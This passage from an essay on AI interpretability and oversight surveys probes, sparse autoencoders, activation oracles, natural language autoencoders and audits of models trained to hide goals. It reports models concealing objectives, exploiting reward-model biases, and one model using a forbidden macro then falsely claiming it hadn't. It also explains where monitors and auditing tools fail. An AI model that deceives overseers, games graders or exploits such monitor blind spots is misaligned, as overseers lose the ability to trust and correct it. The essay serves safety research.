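This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants AI systems to give human-style reasons. Asking for reasons is mostly harmless, and reading them is often useful. But a developer that rewards a model for acceptable-sounding reasons will tend to get more of them whether or not the behaviour improves, and will lose some of its evidence about that behaviour. A developer could train the explanations it shows to users and leave the reasoning alone. Overseers should then rely on the reasoning to catch faults, and treat the trained explanation as a promise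 about how the system will behave, to be checked like the bank's refusal letters.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders mostly depend on developers to tell them whether a model's reasoning is still worth reading. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring to work, and propose that developers report on each:

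- The model must write out its reasoning and need to do so for complex tasks. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to the raw text and to the relevant details of the model's design.
- People must be able to read it, which a legibility score would track.
- It must match the computation, which a varied set of faithfulness tests would measure.
- The monitor must catch harmful behaviour. Developers would report how much of it gets past.
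- The reasoning must add something, so developers would compare monitors that can read it with monitors that see only the model's actions.

They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. No company had reported on all five conditions, but at least one had reported on each condition, so the full set seems feasible.

The companies' disclosures are not reassuring. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was much less monitorable than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but said the reasoning was still legible and informative.

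OpenAI's second admission weakens METR's argument, which is strongest for behaviour that a model can't manage without writing out its reasoning. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, fewer kinds of misbehaviour will require written reasoning. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each word. OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this.

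Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will make it embarrassing for a company to let monitorability decline, and will reassure each company that its competitors are making the same sacrifices to preserve it. The first public test was discouraging, since OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew much criticism and released the model anyway. Most of the published figures also come from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw reasoning. Developers have reasons to withhold it, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat the audit with deeper access.

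## Experiments on features and circuits inside models

As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, overseers have more reason to look for it in the activations. Researchers either search for something they can already name, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game, or split the activations into parts and then name them. In both cases, they then need to alter what they found and check whether the output changes, because a model can contain information it doesn't use.

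### Black and white, or mine and yours

A linear probe is the simplest of these tools. It scores each possible answer by multiplying the numbers in an activation by a fixed set of weights for that answer and adding up the results, then picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) applied probes to OthelloGPT, a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Players take turns placing black or white discs, and any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between two of a player's own change colour. The training data didn't describe the board, and the researchers tested whether the model represented it anyway. A linear probe performed badly at identifying whether each square was black, white or empty. A more flexible,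 non-linear probe performed well, which suggested that the model stored the board in some complicated form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. Their linear probe for black, white and empty classified 75 percent of squares correctly. A linear probe for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent was correct for 99.6 percent. The model seems to represent discs as "mine" and "yours". "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe's fixed weights can't convert one description into the other. The non-linear probe could do so by also using whose turn it was.

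Even the 75 percent was less impressive than it sounds, because *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the black-and-white probe did worse than a prediction based only on where the discs had been placed, ignoring every change of colour. An overseer with only that probe would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't track the board. The researchers had described the board as a spectator sees it, while the model represented it as a player does. Humans use both descriptions, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model's concepts are alien.

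To check that the model used this representation, Nanda and colleagues pushed the model's activations in the "mine" direction for a disc that was really "yours", then compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

The board representation still doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because a simpler rule is enough when few squares are empty. But changing the board representation late in the game changed the predictions almost as reliably as it did earlier. The model therefore seems to have at least two ways of reaching the same moves, and diagnosing and repairing only one of them might not change its behaviour.

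### Probes for truth

Overseers would find it more useful to know whether a model represents a statement as true than to know which disc positions it represents. The probes researchers have trained to detect this handle the word "not" poorly. If the training sentences are all like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", a probe could classify every one correctly by detecting names that usually occur together, but it would then label "Paris is not in France" as true.

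In work that preceded their conditions for belief, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that did well on plain statements did not generalize to negated ones. Training the probes on negated sentences may fix this error, but it doesn't show that they will work on sentences with "if" or "unless", or on a character's lies in a story. A truth probe is probably safe to use only on the kinds of sentence it has been tested on, and a model deceiving its overseers could write other kinds.

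### How a sparse autoencoder decides what to keep

To rebuild an activation *x*, a sparse autoencoder first calculates a strength for each feature in its dictionary, setting any negative strength to zero. It then adds up the features' patterns, each multiplied by its strength, to get a rebuilt activation *x̂*. In the standard version, training makes the following total as small as possible, where *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the strengths:

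‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second penalises the use of features, scaled by λ, a number the researchers choose. In an invented example, an autoencoder can rebuild an activation with two features whose strengths add up to 4, leaving an error of 0.5, or with twenty features whose strengths add up to 9, leaving an error of 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.9 and 1.0, so training favours the two features. Lowering λ to 0.01 changes the totals to 0.54 and 0.19, so training favours the twenty.

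The features depend partly on the researchers' choices, and a short list of them leaves something out by design. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to 34 million features for the middle layer of one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

The part of an activation that an autoencoder leaves out can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how well a model predicts text when a rebuilt activation replaces the original at a single layer. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders have changed since then, but an overseer looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour can't assume that its cause is among the features the autoencoder kept.

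### From features to a graph

A list of active features doesn't show which ones led to the answer. For that, researchers use transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the activation itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained one with 30 million features across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then used it to build attribution graphs in four steps:

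1. They replaced the model's neurons with the transcoder's features, but kept the attention patterns from the original run on the prompt.
2. They added "error nodes" to make up the difference wherever the replacement departed from the original.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. They removed the weak contributions, then grouped and named the remaining features by hand.

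The third step is simple because, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the method holds the attention patterns and other complications fixed, so contributions add up. For example, a "say Austin" feature with a strength of 3.5 might get 2 from a readable "Texas" feature, 1 from a readable "say a capital" feature, and 0.5 from an unreadable error node.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the replacement model with its corrections can match the original model exactly on a given prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so a graph could match perfectly and still explain very little if its error nodes accounted for most of the output.

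That is why the team also changed features in the original model, as when they replaced Texas with California. They chose their labels before seeing the effects, which makes it harder to invent an explanation to match the results. Even in this simple example, they found a shortcut alongside the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

Some graphs contain steps that people would recognise as reasoning. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes one in which the model read about a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea. The model had to suggest another symptom to ask about. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named the condition. When researchers suppressed them, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis,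 a problem with the bile ducts. A doctor could use this account of the model's reasoning without any training in AI.

When a model was writing a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it started the second line. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. "It planned the rhyme" is a human-style reason, and here it correctly predicts the effect of suppressing the planned word. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so we can't safely assume that the same explanation will hold for another poem.

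Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and naming of nodes for a set of questions about state capitals, which should save time, but it doesn't help with prompts whose graphs provide little insight.

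### Adding 36 and 59

People usually add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance. If so, the model is much like the shoppers who praised the last pair of stockings, because it gives an explanation that would be plausible for anyone, whether or not that explanation applies to the model itself.

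The model's explanation is false, but a child can follow the true one, which is that the model estimated the total and worked out the last digit. Many adults do something similar when they check a bill. The case is a serious problem for overseers who rely on a model's own explanation of how it works, but almost no problem for those who only require that somebody be able to explain it.

Other models may be closer to the school method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that linear probes can read carries from the activations of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) used trained probes to recover carries from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as it adds three long numbers. But one human idea does not always correspond to one mechanism. People learn subtraction as addition in reverse, but *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that fewer than a fifth of the neurons most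 important for addition in Llama 3 8B were also among the most important for subtraction.

### Checking an account by swapping states

If a probe detects the carry in a model's activations during addition, the model may still not use it as a carry. Causal abstraction specifies exactly what would have to be true for the model to do so. An account of how the model works consists of variables, such as "the carry", and rules that connect them. Researchers match each variable to a part of the model's activations. The account is a causal abstraction of the model if changing any of those parts has the same effect on the model's output as changing the matching variable has on the account's output.

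The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers take an internal state from one run of the model and put it into another. Suppose they think they have found the state that represents the carry, and want to check whether the model really adds as it says it does. They could proceed as follows:

- They run the model on 36 + 52, which makes 88 and involves no carry.
- They run it on 36 + 59, which does involve a carry, and record the state.
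- They run 36 + 52 again, but put the recorded state in place of the original one.

The school method still gives 6 + 2 = 8 for the units, but the tens are now 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the model should answer 98. If it still answers 88, the state isn't acting as a carry. If it answers 95, the researchers have probably moved much more than a carry.

In symbols, write *M* for the model, *A* for the account, *V* for a variable and *h* for the matching state. The account passes if, for every pair of inputs,

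*M*(first input, with *h* taken from the second) = *A*(first input, with *V* taken from the second).

In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the two sides agree. This is a much stricter test than asking whether an explanation sounds right, and it works equally well for explanations in human terms and for ones like "ends in 91".

This method has two weaknesses. First, an account that agrees with the model on 90 percent of pairs is wrong about the rest, and nobody knows in advance whether those include the behaviour an overseer fears. Second, researchers choose how to match the account's variables to the model's activations. If they allow a complicated enough match, the matching procedure can perform the computation they attribute to the model, just as the non-linear probe could compute colours that OthelloGPT didn't directly represent.

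### Can auditors find what a model is hiding?

For oversight, these tools have to find things that nobody has pointed out. To test this, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. The goal was to get high scores from reward models (models that score another model's outputs during training) by exploiting their biases. Teams who didn't know the goal then looked for it with various auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Anthropic reports that its methods revealed features for exploiting the biases, although the model did not readily admit the goal when asked.

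This is evidence that an audit can uncover a concealed goal. But four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and people who have been told the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

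The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without using the model's internals. It had another model write many varied openings, which the test model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

Tools that read or changed activations did worse. On the test models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models given the more effective training against confessing, they lowered the rate by about four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

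Tools that examine a model's internals did help in individual cases. One test model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, but in 15 of 16 with either of two tools that needed no access to the model's internals.

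The agent itself caused some of the failures. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The autoencoder gave the agent a good clue by showing features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same clues.

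These results could also overstate how well tools work when they don't look inside the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited models with planted biases and found that the more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor without internal tools found it (correlation 0.79). Those tools might do worse on a model that was better at hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a study in which Taylor and colleagues had people look for models that deliberately underperformed, and access to inputs and outputs was not enough.

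On the other hand, the hidden behaviours came from brief extra training, which tends to leave clear traces in the activations. That should have favoured the internal tools, but they still came second. For now, a company with a limited audit budget should probably spend most of it on varied conversations with the model, and use internal tools when those conversations reveal nothing or when it needs to know what caused something they revealed.

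### Is it the wrong way to study AI?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think mechanistic interpretability as a whole is mistaken. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while people can work only with explanations of about a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could have built a far smaller model. A short explanation therefore has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

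They also cite disappointing results from past experiments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's output, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a large model called Chinchilla used for one task, but those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

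The argument about size counts against explaining a whole model, but an explanation of one behaviour can be short, as in the 491 case, without implying that anyone could have built a smaller Claude. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer because attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time. An overseer who has understood a hundred of these graphs still has to guess how the model will handle the next prompt.

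Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, find the pattern associated with a trait such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it. This is much less work than tracing circuits, and it may well be a better way to control a model. But when Sheshadri and colleagues pushed their test models towards honesty in *AuditBench*, the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent, partly because the models produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

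Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the Othello result, takes a more moderate view. He used to think interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because he believed a deceptive AI could easily fake its words but not its internal states. He now thinks this reasoning applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to internal ones, which have deep problems too. He doubts that either will be reliable enough for a system far more intelligent than people unless researchers find something much better, but he still wants to use both.

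His reason is that the two kinds of test may miss different models. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 percent of dangerous models and internal tests miss 50 percent. If the misses are unrelated, only 10 percent of dangerous models will get past both. If every dangerous model that gets past the behavioural tests also gets past the internal ones, the figure stays at 20 percent. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has a collection of models that really are deceptive.

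*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now picks practical safety problems and measures whether its methods help to solve them.

Developers use "unlearning" to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked at individual neurons in models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seem to have hidden the facts instead of removing them. A developer who only asked the model questions might have believed that the unlearning had worked.

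### Are single neurons easier to understand than people thought?

Autoencoders became popular because researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons. A neuron is a single unit in the part of a layer that transforms each token's list of numbers, and when active, it adds a fixed pattern to that list. In one well-known example, the same neuron in an image-recognition model was active for pictures of cats' faces and for pictures of cars seen from the front. Many researchers concluded that networks save space by using one neuron for unrelated concepts.

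Nick Cammarata helped to establish this but now disputes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the open model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by their most generous measure.

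He thinks that most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job gradually expands to include neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the combination arbitrary. But he acknowledges that his 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include, and he advises against taking it too seriously.

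Others have reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit traced through neurons can have about as few components as one traced through autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

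Tigges's team also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The accuracy was this high partly because the comparison was with random text, and a passage about the *Titanic* is easy to distinguish from a random one. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity predicted from the description, which undid 73 percent of the repairable damage.

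*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the blogger inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, with the share falling from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Google's Gemma 3 family. But they needed more neurons in absolute terms. The largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, and a person would have to read all of them, even if each one is readable.

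In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

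If these findings hold up, the basic parts of language models are less alien than many researchers feared. This makes sense for systems that learned from human writing, and it may not extend to a program like AlphaZero, which didn't. But familiar parts can combine in unfamiliar ways, as they do when Claude adds 36 and 59. Readable neurons would also give overseers only a vocabulary for beliefs and goals, and overseers would still have to find out which ones a model has.

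The descriptions may also be least reliable where overseers need them most. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. But researchers mostly describe neurons using the text that activates them most strongly, which is unlikely to include such situations. For instance, the automatic description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention the name, so an auditor searching the descriptions for signs of password cracking would have had little reason to look at that neuron.

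## Translating a model's internal states into sentences

Even with a good description of every neuron, an auditor would have to combine thousands of descriptions to work out what a model was doing at one moment. Some researchers now give the whole activation to a second language model, which describes it in a few sentences. This is a compromise between demanding human-style reasons and accepting nonhuman representations, because the model under study keeps its own representations and overseers still get ordinary English. But overseers have to trust the second model, which nobody can fully inspect.

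### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained to answer questions about that model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave the oracle a question and a few placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they rescaled an activation from the original model to the length of the oracle's own activation, then added the two. They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Depending on the example, the oracle had to say what instructions the original model had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or predict the words before or after the activation.

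The next test used models trained to play Taboo, which hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracles named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. The gap was smaller, 59 percent to 52 percent, when models followed hidden coded instructions.

The secret word in the Taboo test makes a good test because the prompt doesn't give it away. An activation often holds enough information to reconstruct the text the model was reading, so an oracle could recover that text and answer from it without revealing anything else about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the text matched or beat such translators on some standard tests, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that this problem makes oracles hard to evaluate.

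Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and don't express doubt. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked four oracles to name secret words and state their confidence. The oracles were right between 17 and 65 percent of the time, and their stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle, reading a model that was hiding the word "blue", gave 100 percent confidence to both a right answer and a wrong one.

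Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked much better. In the "blue" example, this gave the right answer 75 percent and the wrong one 10 percent. Having the oracle choose from a list of 20 candidate words worked best and more than doubled accuracy in some cases. But an overseer can write such a list only if she already has a good idea of what the model might be hiding.

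Training an oracle on the very model under suspicion can make it worse at revealing what that model hides. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this with models hiding one of five words. For models trained only to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret word, named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71 percent of the time, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word only 35 percent. Probes could still find the word in those oracles' own activations, so the information had reached them but they didn't report it.

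A likely reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was in all the training activations but was never the answer to a question. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and all the models were versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that it is absent from the activations.

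### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a model's response to a request about electronic locks, it invented an explanation involving memorable brand names. Their natural language autoencoder, the translation tool that Anthropic used in the 491 case, needs neither questions nor known answers. It has two parts, a verbaliser that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and they learn together:

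1. The researchers take an activation from one layer of the model, usually about two-thirds of the way through, as it reads some text.
2. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces a list of numbers.
4. A program measures how far this list is from the original activation. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them.

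If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss:

average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained. This compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

For example, if always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7. For a perfect reconstruction, the fraction is 1.

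An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because its prompts have never contained an activation. The researchers therefore began with a "warm start". They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise the information a language model would need to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for the three Claude models studied.

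Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true. The two parts could learn a private code in which "purple" meant French history, and the loss would be just as low. In some early runs without a warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The warm start gives the verbaliser a readable style, and a further penalty discourages large departures from that style.

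The team checked for a private code by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing still deteriorated during training, and the team expects that enough training would produce a code.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that the reconstruction score can't establish whether the words in the text carry their ordinary meanings. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "reward" and "penalty" everywhere and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. Every score stays the same, but a person reading the text would mistake rewards for penalties and penalties for rewards. Overseers therefore need another test of whether the sentences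 are right.

### Editing the description to change the behaviour

One such test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that point.

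This worked about half the time, with the model ending the couplet on "mouse" or "house". Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The test shows that the description identified something that influences the rhyme, but it is weak evidence of a plan, because adding anything related to mice might make "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its standing instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference to the activation at the end of the formula. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. Since the edit didn't mention odd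 numbers, the model must have used the altered information to choose one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld reply that the altered state could equally represent the instructions, or be a tendency towards a particular kind of output. Researchers could help to separate these readings by telling the model to get the lowest reward it could and then making the same edit. The model should now choose even numbers if it believes they are penalised, but should still choose odd ones if the edit merely pushes it towards them.

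The effect may be too fragile for that. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

### Finding faults nobody had thought of

The strongest case for the tool comes from faults its users had not anticipated. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The model seemed strongly inclined to treat the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data.

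The researchers used the descriptions to decide where to look, and found the evidence in the training data. It's hard to think of a question they could have asked an activation oracle that would have led them to the same discovery, unless they had already suspected the cause.

The tool's descriptions have also contained signs of misconduct that a model didn't admit. Anthropic told a version of Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that run a set of commands). The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. The model wrote nothing about misleading whoever graded the work, but the descriptions mentioned it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found similar signs of reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

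Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The model had learned about 52 of these biases from invented documents describing a fictitious Oxford study, and was then trained to act on 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. Agents with the translation tool succeeded more often than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

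The tool didn't always help. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the tool gave them no advantage. It also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. And it worked only when trained on a suitable layer of the model. Tools trained on a later layer described particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

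The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had the fictitious study in its own weights. What it wrote about "known reward model biases" may have come from those weights as well as from the activation. The source may not matter to an auditor looking for leads, but it does matter if she wants to know what the audited model was representing when it added chocolate to a recipe.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) offer another way to look for planted faults. They subtracted a model's activations from those of a version trained to hide a Taboo word, and had a verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. This could help a developer check what a round of training has changed, if the earlier model is available.

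### Measuring unspoken test awareness

Models increasingly recognise tests without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent, but the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

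Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure unstated awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, translated the activations at those tokens into text, and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. The model declined to do so without mentioning a test in its reasoning, but one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

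Nobody can observe directly whether the model thinks it is in a test. The researchers instead made three kinds of change that ought to affect this, and checked whether their measure moved as expected:

- **Tests compared with real use.** The measure flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.
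- **Changes to the activations.** The researchers pushed the activations towards or away from a pattern linked to being tested. On all six tests they tried, the measure rose or fell accordingly.
- **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote the questions in 11 tests to resemble ordinary requests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same each time, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

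These results make it likely that the measure tracks something real, but that may not be a belief. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that represented only the artificial style of a prompt would respond in the same way to all three changes. The recognition might also come from the verbaliser. Some descriptions name the benchmark a question came from, and a language model that knows those benchmarks could identify one from traces of the question in the activation, even if the model under study hadn't.

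Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. A score of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20 percent probability to being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens often missed the relevant passage.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The trained model produced the symbol on 99.7 percent of questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam, compared with 14.8 percent of ordinary user conversations. When the researchers told it it was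 not being tested, the rate fell below 1 percent on every dataset.

They then tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the symbol from earlier activations: linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation makes more likely. On a typical dataset, the best version of the lens would rank a response with the symbol above one without it about 72 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the best probe, 63 percent for the best oracle and 50 percent for guessing. These figures come from the best of many versions, so they probably overstate how well the tools work.

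The experiment didn't include natural language autoencoders, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's measure, but it does provide a good way to test that measure. The symbol is also an imperfect record of awareness. The model used it for exam-like questions but only rarely for many safety tests, even though the original Qwen model sometimes remarked on the purpose of such tests. On one set of harmful requests, the model used the symbol 5 percent of the time, but 94 percent of the time when the researchers told it that it was being tested. So the symbol may mostly mean "this looks like an exam", which is not the suspicion that worries overseers most.

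### False details

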